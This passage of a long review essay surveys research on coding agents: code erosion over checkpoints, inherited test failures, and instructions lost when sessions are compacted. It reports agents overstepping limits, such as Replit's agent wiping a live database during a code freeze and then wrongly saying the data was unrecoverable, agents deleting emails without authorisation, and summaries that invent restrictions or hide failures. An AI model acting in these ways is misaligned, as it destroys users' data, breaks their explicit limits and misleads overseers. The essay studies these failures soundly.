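Restructuring code needs no guesswork. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote its 140-line function, it had the description of structural search and all the existing code. Opus 4.5 likewise had the information about the third value when it copied its number-reading function. Both agents failed to restructure their code, which is the danger Cunningham warned about.

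However, the benchmark gives agents some reasons to leave old code alone. Each checkpoint starts without the conversation from the previous one, so the agent has to work out from the code why it was written that way. A person extending a program they wrote last week remembers at least some of the reasons. The hidden tests from earlier checkpoints also still count, and the agent can't run them, so it won't find out if a reorganisation breaks something its own tests don't cover. Adding another branch is safer, and with the plain prompt the agent gets no reward for doing anything else, so a human contractor on the same terms might well do it too.

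An experiment could separate the two failures by giving some agents all five code_search descriptions at the start, giving others the same descriptions one by one, and comparing their final code. Lack of foresight would explain most of the problem if the agents that saw all five at the start produced much better designs, but not if they still wrote the 140-line function.

Chapados and colleagues tested something closer to restructuring. After each code change, their agents received a short report listing every changed function with a complexity above 6, along with an instruction to bring those functions under that limit. A comparison group got the same general advice about good code after each change, but no measurements. In that group, average erosion at the final checkpoint ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the reports, it stayed at or below 0.022 at every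 checkpoint for all four models. The agents went back and edited around nine in ten of the listed functions.

So agents can reorganise their code if something tells them where to look. How deep the reorganisation goes is less clear, because much of it was splitting. The researchers recalculated the scores as if every function with a single caller were still part of that caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. But the splits weren't all cosmetic. The programs of those three models also had 14% to 21% fewer branch points in total. When the researchers looked at the 20 largest improvements in the runs of two of the models, 17 had divided the code into sensible, separately testable parts. (The fourth model, Haiku, had little erosion to remove.)

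A complexity limit also can't reveal that an agent has chosen the wrong overall approach. An agent could keep every function short and still try to do structural search with regular expressions.

There is one account of agents failing to recover from bad structure in a real project, given by HumanLayer founder Dex Horthy in the Agentic AI Foundation interview *Dex Horthy*. For three or four months, the company let agents build software with light supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. The program reached 30,000 to 40,000 lines, with four processes that communicated in several different ways, and the company eventually abandoned it. No human team did the same job for comparison. HumanLayer also benefits from this story because it sells tools that help people supervise coding agents.

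### Is eroded code harder to extend?

The measures so far mostly reflect whether code looks hard to extend. Orlanski and colleagues tested whether agents with more eroded code do worse at the next checkpoint, as they should if erosion makes code harder to extend. They found almost no correlation (−0.018) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint. Erosion correlated slightly more with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167), but much less than the number of lines did (0.502). The researchers also tried eight other versions of the erosion formula, with different thresholds and weights for size, and none predicted the pass rate well.

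Similarly, the agents that received complexity reports had close to zero erosion, yet they passed about as many hidden tests as the comparison group. Chapados and colleagues suspect that the programs are too small, and the series of changes too short, for good structure to help. That is plausible, since a person can also manage with a messy program of a few thousand lines. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, worked with much larger programs and also found no effect on pass rates, though the agents cost somewhat more to run on messier code.

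In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had agents add 60 business rules, one after another, to one feature of a web application for a veterinary clinic. In one version of the application, built with the popular framework Spring, each new rule went into an existing function. In the other, each rule became a new function in a chain. Total complexity was about the same in both versions, and they differed mainly in where the complexity was located. Contrary to what the usual advice would suggest, the agents did better on measures of comprehension, cost and time with the Spring version, where the complexity was concentrated.

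Sagenschneider makes OfficeFloor, the framework used in the other version, so the finding is more credible because it goes against his own interest. But the agents had presumably seen far more Spring code than OfficeFloor code in training, and that familiarity alone could have made the Spring version easier for them.

Agents may still choose designs that are hard to extend in ways that erosion doesn't measure. For example, the free-text phone number doesn't raise the erosion score, because it adds no branches to any function.

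## Does the later cost come from poor design or from behaviour already broken?

An agent's earlier work can make its next task harder through poor design or through bugs. In the sign-up example, storing phone numbers as free text is a design problem. If the form also rejects any number with a plus sign, that is a bug, and phone login built on top of it will shut out foreign customers however good the design is. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of problem code debt and the second an inherited test failure, meaning that the code an agent starts from already fails a test of earlier work.

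Agents need to organise code better to reduce code debt, and to check old behaviour after every change to avoid inherited failures. A low score late in a sequence of tasks doesn't show which of these is needed, because the late tasks may also just be harder.

### The same task from two starting points

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to separate these explanations. It contains 100 sequences of three real changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent does the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once after the project's developers made the earlier changes and once after the agent made them itself. The request, model, limits and hidden tests are the same both times. Each task begins in a fresh session, so the agent has no memory of writing the earlier code.

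The comparison works only if the developers' changes are sound, so the researchers replayed them in order. They kept a sequence only if, after each change, the code passed the tests for that change and all earlier ones, apart from a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code must be the cause.

The first task also ran twice from identical code, so any difference there is due to chance. The runs that went on to use the agent's own code did 1.8 percentage points better.

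### An agent that copied its own error

One sequence comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, which are text files listing the lines that a change adds and removes. The first task was to add a function that reads a diff from a piece of text instead of a file. The developer used StringIO, a standard Python tool that makes text behave like an open file. Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, used splitlines, which cuts text into lines but drops the characters that end them:

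```
list(StringIO("one\ntwo\n"))    # ["one\n", "two\n"]
"one\ntwo\n".splitlines()       # ["one", "two"]
```

The agent's version failed the hidden tests.

The second task was to let the library's main class accept text directly. When the agent started from the developer's code, it converted the text with StringIO and passed. When it started from its own code, it read its earlier function, used splitlines again and failed for the same reason, leaving the library with the bug in two places.

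Both times, the agent may well have followed the habit of handling text the way the file's existing code did. That is usually a good habit, but the results depend on what is in the file. The students Ko and Myers filmed also trusted code they had copied, although that code had worked before. The design wasn't the problem, since splitlines has an option to keep line endings.

### What the pairs showed

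Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models, which gave 1,996 pairs of later tasks. On average, the agents solved about 46% of the later tasks when they started from the developers' code and 40% when they started from their own, a difference of 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, where the agent was building on two of its own changes.

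On a stricter measure, which also requires all earlier tests to pass, success fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Some of that larger gap follows from the definition, because an agent that starts with a failing test can succeed only by fixing a bug it wasn't told about. But agents also broke working code. When they started from the developers' version, they left an earlier test failing in about a quarter of the later tasks they solved.

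The researchers then split the pairs by whether the agent's version already failed earlier tests at the start of the task.

| State of the agent's code at the start | Pairs | Strict success from developers' code | Strict success from agent's code | Difference, strict | Difference, new task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
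| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the next task isn't already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The agent's code already failed earlier tests in 68% of the pairs. These pairs account for about 90% of the overall loss on new tasks, and agents almost never repaired the broken behaviour they inherited.

In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next one started without a feature it might need. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% involved missing or mismatched names, which are less clearly the agent's fault, because a test written for the developers' code may expect the names they chose. But agents' success rate on new tasks was also 4.4 points lower when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, so mismatched names can't explain the whole loss.

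The last row of the table leaves out ten pairs in which the agent's earlier work had already completed the next task, since those would count as successes without any new work. It also leaves out 18 pairs that the researchers couldn't check.

### What the interval rules out

In that last row, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show that agents' code was a better starting point, but a true disadvantage of more than half a point would be hard to reconcile with the data.

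This applies only to the strict measure. For the new task alone, the same 619 pairs give a difference of −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of nearly four points is still plausible. The two measures differ because agents that started from the developers' code solved slightly more new tasks but broke earlier behaviour more often while working on them. The wider interval is probably the better guide to whether agents' code makes the next feature harder to add.

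An average near zero can also hide individual cases of code debt. The library parse_crontab, which reads schedules for recurring jobs, used xrange, a Python 2 function that Python 3 doesn't have. To make the library work under Python 3, the developer defined xrange once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. Later commits from the project's real history added code that used xrange, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed in the agent's version because the name was undefined. The example is a little artificial, since anyone adding that code to the agent's version would probably have run it and seen the error. But the narrower fix left more work for later, and no test at the time could have shown it.

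A more serious limitation is that the pairs with passing code were the easier ones. Agents starting from the developers' code met the strict standard on 54% of them, compared with 24% of the others. If agents write their worst-designed code on the tasks they also get wrong, the harm from that design falls in the group with failing tests, where nobody can separate it from the harm caused by bugs. The study is therefore good evidence that agents' passing code causes little trouble over the next task or two, but weaker evidence that design plays no part in the rest of the loss.

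### Broken behaviour that no test catches

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that inheriting agent-written code made later tasks harder even when that code passed every existing test. They took tasks from four benchmarks of real software projects, removed the bodies of the relevant functions, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept a rewrite only if it passed every test the original code passed and did not already solve the benchmark's task. The same model then attempted that task twice, once on the human code and once on the agent's rewrite.

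Agents did worse on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models on four benchmarks. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Across all runs, the success rate fell from about 53% to 48%, close to the overall loss in SWE-Maintain.

Changes to input checks and error handling helped predict when only the human version would lead to success, raising the odds by a factor of 1.83. The complexity and length of the inherited code didn't help predict this. For example, a human-written function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version fills in "None" and carries on. Both versions pass if no existing test covers the missing value, but this is better described as broken behaviour than as poor design.

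Behaviour that was already broken explains only part of the later cost. Patel and colleagues used a language model to find the causes of failures in which the agent's rewrite behaved differently from the original, and the model traced about a fifth of them to that difference. They haven't identified the causes of roughly three-quarters, and some of those causes could be design problems.

The two studies may disagree about passing code because their later tasks depend on the earlier code to different degrees. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the next task involves the same functions that the agent rewrote. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier ones, so a flaw in the earlier code is less likely to affect them. Patel and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

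### Longer chains of work

The loss can be much larger than 5.6 points. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) had seven models fix chains of three to five related bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the developers had made all the earlier fixes, but only 36.5% when the agents built on their own earlier fixes. The bugs in each chain affect overlapping code, and a fix counts only if existing tests still pass, so the 14.0-point loss is the fairer comparison. The researchers also selected chains that a model could mostly solve from the developers' code, which may widen the gap.

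In one chain, an agent fixing a bug in the hardware-design library Amaranth also rewrote three unrelated files. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another chain, an agent edited only the two files named in the request, while the developers had changed five. A later fix failed because the supporting changes were missing.

Jin and colleagues also tried letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next. This made almost no difference (36.9% instead of 36.5%), so the damage in these short chains seems to come from the state of the code rather than from the agent forgetting its earlier work.

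Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark also known as EvoClaw, tested chains of 9 to 23 larger changes. Agents scored more than 80% when each change started from the developers' code. When they had to build on their own work, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are easy to mistake for pass rates, but each is an average of scores that combine two measures:

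recall = required new tests that now pass ÷ all required new tests

precision = (new tests fixed + 1) ÷ (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A typical change has about 17 new tests and 6,200 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 62 (1%) of the old ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 18 ÷ 80 = 0.225, which gives it a score of 37%. A score of 38% can therefore describe an agent that builds everything it was asked to and breaks a small part of what already worked. No agent passed every test on more than 13.4% of the changes.

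As the chains went on, the stronger agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate while regressions accumulated. This is what we would expect if inherited failures were the main problem. But Deng and colleagues did not reset the agent between changes, so the drop may be partly due to the length of the run.

Regressions are common even when agents are later told which tests fail. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents move a project towards a version that its developers reached, on average, 233 days later. One agent read the list of failing tests and wrote requirements, and the other changed the code, for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the projects, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. The agents were instructed not to run tests themselves, so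 an agent that could run them might have caught some of these regressions before finishing.

The same experiment found signs of poorer design. On the problems they solved, all 20 models' code scored worse than the developers' on a maintainability index, a formula that takes complexity into account. The researchers didn't check whether the poorly rated code was also the code that broke later.

Agents can also fail at large jobs when they start from code written by human developers. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked agents to make all the changes in a software release at once, starting from the developers' code. These jobs involved 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the single-issue tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but 22.9% of the release tasks. A falling score over a long sequence of tasks is therefore weak evidence that problems in the inherited code caused the later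 failures, unless agents also attempted the same late tasks starting from sound code.

### Why eroded code can look harmless

The agents in SlopCodeBench wrote increasingly tangled code, yet Pan and colleagues found no measurable later harm from agents' code that passed its tests. Both results can be right, because bad design has very little time to do harm in SWE-Maintain. The developers' changes had a median of 17 lines, usually in one file, and the median project had 1,744 lines. If the agent's changes were of similar size, it had written only about 2% of a typical project by the time it reached the third task. People had already decided how to store the data and divide up the program, so an agent making two small changes had no opportunity to build a 240-line main function or to decide that phone numbers should be free text.

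SlopCodeBench doesn't show that erosion caused later failures either, since erosion hardly predicted them and the strict solve rate includes inherited failures.

Messy code may make agents do more work before it makes them fail more often. Trivedi and Schmitt gave agents clean and messy versions of the same programs. Agents working on the clean versions returned 34% less often to files they had already edited. They passed about 92% of the hidden tests in both versions, which left little room for cleaner code to raise the score. In SWE-Maintain, when agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens starting from their own code, but they had inherited very little of that code.

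Poor design can also cause the inherited failures. If the code contains two copies of the phone-number check, an agent that has to allow plus signs may change only one, and the next agent inherits a failing test. SWE-Maintain would group this case with broken behaviour, although the duplicated code made the error likely. Such cases should be rare after two changes of 17 lines, but nobody knows how common they are after fifty changes.

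### What a longer paired experiment would show

A longer experiment would have an agent and a human team each build the same program from scratch, through perhaps 20 rounds of new requirements. After rounds 5, 10, 15 and 20, fresh agents would attempt the same next task from three starting points: the team's code, the agent's code unchanged, and the agent's code after somebody has fixed every known failure with the smallest possible changes.

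The gap between the agent's original and repaired code would show how much inherited failures hurt later work. The gap between the repaired code and the team's code would come mostly from design, along with any broken behaviour that the tests had missed. If the second gap stayed near zero through round 20, erosion would matter little to agents on programs of that size. If it grew from round to round, SWE-Maintain ran for too few rounds to reveal the problem. The experiment should record time and cost as well as success, since a bad design may make a task slower and more expensive long before it makes it impossible. The size of each repair would also be informative, because a failure that takes one line to fix is a different problem from one that requires reorganising the program.

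An easier experiment could give SWE-Maintain's agents the tests from earlier tasks. They never see these tests now, though a real project would normally keep them and run them after each change. The results would show how many inherited failures the agents can prevent by running those tests.

Neither SWE-Maintain nor Patel and colleagues' experiment had people do the later tasks, so it's unknown how much people lose by building on their own earlier errors. The developers' code also has an advantage over any other code, because the project's later requests and many of the hidden tests developed from it. A second, independent human team would show how much of the agents' loss comes from that advantage.

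## Why do agents lose track of instructions?

Jin and colleagues tested short bug-fixing chains and found that keeping the conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference. Each new request presumably contained most of what the agent needed, so it had little to remember. But in a long session, a developer may state a rule once at the start and expect the agent to follow it for hours.

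Suppose a developer asks an agent to let companies sign up on a website. The developer adds that company names must stay within 128 characters, because the accounting program that reads this database column cuts off anything longer. Hours later, the agent writes code to import existing customers from a spreadsheet, and the code doesn't check the length of their names. This could have happened in four ways:

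- The model still had the instruction in its context and neglected it.
- The scaffold had compacted the session, and the summary left the instruction out.
- The summary distorted the instruction, for example by recording that the accounting program already handles long names.
- The model had the instruction, but later material outweighed it, such as a request to import every row of a spreadsheet full of long names.

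A record of the text the model last received shows whether an instruction was still there. It is much harder to tell whether the model failed to use the instruction or something else outweighed it, because the record contains the instruction in both cases.

In 14.9% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, agents failed because they neglected specifications. Those specifications were probably still in context, because half of the failed runs lasted 27 steps or fewer and few would have needed compaction.

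### How an agent compacts a session

Tirmazi and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Codex does it:

1. The scaffold counts the tokens in the session and compares them with a threshold somewhat below the model's context window.
2. When the count passes the threshold, the scaffold sends the model the whole history with a fixed prompt asking for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there.
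4. When the text grows too long again, the scaffold compacts the earlier summary together with everything that has happened since.

In the invented example, the summary might read:

> Company sign-up form finished, all tests pass. Company details are stored in the accounts table. Next: import existing customers from customers.csv.

The summary is accurate and useful, but it omits the 128-character limit. The agent writes the import, and the tests pass because none of them uses a long name. The accounting program then truncates a 140-character company name. The scaffold makes later summaries from this one, so they can't restore the limit.

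The full transcript usually stays in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Summarizing the whole transcript again for every call would be too slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes each time.

Other scaffolds vary the procedure. Claude Code first tries measures that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, and OpenCode can delete old outputs. *CompactionRL* (2026) repeats the original task in the prompt that asks for the summary, and keeps the most recent steps word for word. That prompt would then repeat the 128-character limit each time, provided the developer had put it in the original task and not in a later message.

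Every form of compaction discards information before anyone knows what the agent will need. Even knowing the future questions may not be enough. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a session containing 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was among them. Answers based on the compacted text were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed to check whether an item is in a set, made far fewer errors in the same space. The test shows that a summary can use its space poorly even when its purpose is clear, though few people would expect a prose summary to preserve 15,000 items.

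### How many instructions survive

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "side constraints", which are instructions about how to do a task that keep applying as the work goes on, such as "Don't delete any emails until I confirm." They wrote 15 of these and added each to the first user message of 150 sessions of about 100,000 tokens. The sessions covered chats, tool use and online research. They then compacted the sessions in several ways and had a language model judge whether the constraint was still there.

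On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints. Two methods that don't write summaries, one of which keeps only the last five turns, kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but it kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Constraints survived more often when they came late in the session, when the user marked them as important, and when the session was short. With 10,000 tokens of history, the better compactors kept about 90% of the constraints in sessions with tools.

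Retention was low in both the chat and the research sessions. Wang and colleagues built each chat session by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first one might well look irrelevant by the last. That doesn't apply to the research sessions, which were single, continuous runs. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, using the runs of the coding agents that worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

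Most of those compactors used small or open-weight models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested the stronger models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, even though the models had been explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Over all compactions, Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

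| Instructions tested | Share kept after compaction |
|---|---|
| Constraints inserted into long sessions (Wang and colleagues) | 17% on average |
| Constraints from GitHub issues, in coding runs (Wang and colleagues) | 28.6% at most |
| Three rules for rebuilding a program, first compaction (Salle and colleagues) | about 69% |
| Users' constraints in real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 81% |

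The average number of missing rules rose from 0.9 after the first compaction to 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. Losses should build up because each summary is made from the last, but these averages may exaggerate how fast that happens. Models whose context grows quickly compact more often, so they produce more of the late summaries. If those models also drop the most rules, the average will rise even if no single run gets worse.

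The last row of the table comes from 44 sessions of people using Claude Code. Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and sorted them by type. The next summary left out only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model's summary mostly keeps what the model needs to continue, and it can continue without a record of what it isn't allowed to change.

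Lost rules may not affect a benchmark score. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the scaffold compacted early and often or late and rarely. They could reread their earlier work on disk, and the goal never changed. An agent could also recover the 128-character limit if the database column had that limit, either by reading the column's definition or by getting an error from a longer name. If only the developer's message mentioned the limit, the agent could not recover it.

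### What agents do once a rule is gone

An agent that has lost a rule might not break it, because it may have no reason to do what the rule forbids. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) used nine tasks that give the agent a reason. In one, a company forbids the agent to email anyone outside the company, and a user later asks it to send a contract to an external lawyer. Seven models attempted each task three times per condition.

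No model broke a rule that was fully visible in its context. After one compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models were given no rules, they acted in ways that would have broken them in 47% of runs.

Two further tests support the view that the missing rule caused the violations. In the first, a panel of three models judged whether the rule was still in the summary for 81 of the compacted runs. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 runs where it was missing and in none of the 18 where it remained. In the second, Chen put the rule back into summaries that had omitted it, and the share of runs in which GLM-5.1 broke it fell from 60% to zero.

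The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of runs with its own summaries, but in only 13% with GLM's. GLM broke them more often with DeepSeek's summaries (53% of runs) than with its own (7%).

These rates depend on how short the summaries are, and Chen deliberately kept them short. Cutting the length limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%. The losses also mattered most for rules specific to one organisation, as a 128-character limit would be. Compaction raised violations of those rules by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points, because the models mostly refuse requests to break those norms anyway.

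Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in an email inbox. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a user message prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the constraint was missing from the compaction summary.

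The researchers then repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, even though the instruction was now recent. In at least one session, the summary had also turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails. If that was common, the agent was choosing between an instruction to wait and a task that required deleting emails. Restoring a lost instruction may not be enough if the summary has also changed the goal.

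### Rules that nobody gave

Summaries can also contain permissions and prohibitions that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often this happens, using simulated office and coding tasks with a complete record of what the agent was allowed to do. In one run, someone approved a change at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3, but the agent recorded in its summary that he had approved it with a condition. In another run, the agent asked to publish release notes to the wrong place and was refused. It then wrote in its summary that publishing them at all required "explicit approval", although publishing them to the right place required none.

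Such errors were uncommon. In a set of new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries contained invented restrictions and 0.1% contained false permissions. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%. These are probably underestimates, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple automatic filter had flagged. People who rechecked a sample also found more errors than the AI readers had.

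Chu tested whether the false sentences changed what the agent did by restarting runs from the moment of compaction, with the false sentence either left in or replaced by neutral filler. Removing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu chose to combine those runs only after seeing the results. The drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

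Removing invented restrictions had less effect. In the test Chu had planned in advance, the agent asked for unnecessary confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the false sentence and 119 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent may have inferred the restriction from the rest of the summary or tended to ask anyway.

One easily fixed cause was the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' standing instructions. When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

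The models Chu tested are all small, but according to Chu, OpenAI has reported similar problems in its own models during training. In one case, an agent obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had invented in a summary. OpenAI also flagged summaries containing instructions to hide failures or make up missing data, at rates of 2.15% for one model and 0.27% for another.

### Do distant instructions fade?

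Many people explain forgotten instructions by saying that the model gives an instruction less weight as it gets further away, even though it is still in the context and hasn't been lost to compaction. This idea has some support from the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*, which showed that language models of the time answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or the end.

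The recent article *AI Coding Agents Drift From Your Specs the Longer They Run* claims that an agent's original rules lose influence over a session of several hours, and attributes this finding to a paper on "constraint decay". That paper, *Constraint decay* by Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), instead tested how well agents built the same web service under a growing number of structural requirements. At first they only had to use a particular web framework. The researchers then added a layered architecture, a specific database, and a specific library for communicating with the database. The capable agents' pass rate on tests of the service's behaviour fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the fewest requirements to the most.

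But the agents received all the requirements in the first prompt, so the experiment varied the number of requirements, not how far back they were or how long the session had lasted. The scores also measured only whether the service worked, so they don't show whether the agent had forgotten a requirement. Faulty database code was the leading cause of failure, which suggests the added requirements made the job harder to do correctly. GPT-5.2's score even rose, from 27% to 48%, when Dente and colleagues added the database library to the other requirements.

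Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, varied distance directly. They use the term coherence debt for the number of facts that an edit depends on but that the model has neither in its context nor in its memory from training. In one experiment, an agent had eight pieces of work, each needing a value from a separate file and each checked by four tests. The researchers removed some of the values:

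| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing value caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. But the distance between a fact and the edit that needed it had no visible effect. Agents used the fact just as reliably when 128,000 characters of other text separated the two as when they were side by side. In another test, the researchers stated sixteen rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks in a row. Across seven trials and about 140,000 tokens, the agent followed every rule every time without rereading them.

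This is good evidence against a large effect of distance, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because the agents succeeded nearly every time and had little room to do better. The evidence also covers only part of the context window of current models. At roughly four characters per token, 128,000 characters is about 32,000 tokens, and even 140,000 tokens is only about a seventh of a million-token window.

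The best evidence for fading comes from *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026). A model read eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session and later had to write a detailed report on the incident. Some rules required something, such as an incident number, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 always included the number, but it followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time when the report was due at turn 5 and only 33% when it was due at turn 16. Two of the three other models that Gamage examined rule by rule showed the same pattern. The third, Gemma 4 31B, followed the rules almost perfectly.

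Some of these failures seem to occur more because other text outweighs the instruction than because the instruction fades. A request for a long, detailed report strongly invites bullet points, and the model was already breaking the rule against them in a quarter of cases at turn 5. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context, and the number of turns had no additional effect. The sessions included long descriptions of cloud-computing tools, and in the two models for which Gamage ran the comparison, most or all of the effect came from the content of those descriptions rather than their length.

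That may also explain why Mohammadi and colleagues found no fading. An agent that needs a value to finish an edit has a reason to look for it, wherever it is. A ban on bullet points has to take effect at the moment the model would otherwise write one, but nothing about the task prompts the model to look for the ban.

Models can fail to follow an instruction even when it is the last thing they have read. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions from 29 people, copied them at various points and added an unrelated question or request to each copy. One test asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. After a coding session, some models broke this instruction and gave much longer answers. Distance can't be the reason, because the instruction was at the very end of the input, and the style of the preceding session apparently had more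 influence than the instruction.

In the same study, Ding and colleagues asked models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" to see whether a long session changed how they present themselves. A model that would normally reply that it has no preferences might instead choose Python. In a detailed comparison based on one session, 17 of 23 models changed noticeably. The change was often present at the earliest point the researchers measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards, and compaction neither reliably reversed it nor made it worse. So an agent can change its manner early in a session without having lost anything from its context, and such a change is weak evidence of whether it still remembers a 128-character limit.

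Whether current agents follow an instruction depends much more on whether it is still in the context than on how far back it appears. The next most important factors are what else is in the context and whether the instruction conflicts with the model's usual behavior.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he was able to recover it. In screenshots Lemkin posted online, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked", and ignored his instructions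 to ask first.

If that account is accurate, the freeze was still in the agent's context, and the agent either neglected it or gave more weight to a database that seemed broken. But the account is weak evidence, because the model wrote it afterwards from the text it had by then, which included Lemkin's complaints. The agent could have mentioned the freeze because he had just reminded it. The public reports don't include the model's input just before it ran the command, so they can't rule out that compaction had removed the instruction.

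*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding assistants, includes a case in which a user told an agent "Do NOT modify any existing code". The agent then changed core configuration files, and the system no longer started.

Replit responded by separating applications' live databases from their development databases. This works whether or not forgotten instructions caused the deletion, because an agent can't delete live data it can't reach.

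### Forgetting that leaves no trace

People forget instructions too, and programmers returning from an interruption sometimes search the code to find out what they were doing. But a person often remembers the gist. A developer who heard about the 128-character limit in March may have forgotten the number by May but still remember that the accounting program restricted names, which is enough to prompt a question. However, a developer who has forgotten the whole conversation will write the same faulty import as the agent. None of these studies gave people and agents the same instruction and compared how long they retained it.

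After compaction, the agent has no such partial memory of an instruction unless the summary includes one. If the instruction is left out, nothing in the surrounding text shows that it is missing. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Scores didn't improve, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. They measured task scores, not whether the agent followed instructions, but both likely suffer because an agent has little reason to search its history for an instruction if nothing suggests there was one.

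Some agents do ask when they can see that something is missing. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed all the values that a job depended on, Claude Opus reported being blocked in all eight trials, Fable in six of eight and Sonnet in two. GPT-5 in Codex never did, and produced a confident wrong answer every time. In these trials, the agent could notice that a file or value it needed wasn't there. When a line about name lengths is dropped, the agent has no sign that anything is missing, so even the most careful of these models would have nothing to report.

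While an instruction stays in its context, a good model may well follow it more reliably than a person would. Few people could hear sixteen rules once and follow all of them through 96 unrelated tasks.

### Keeping instructions in view

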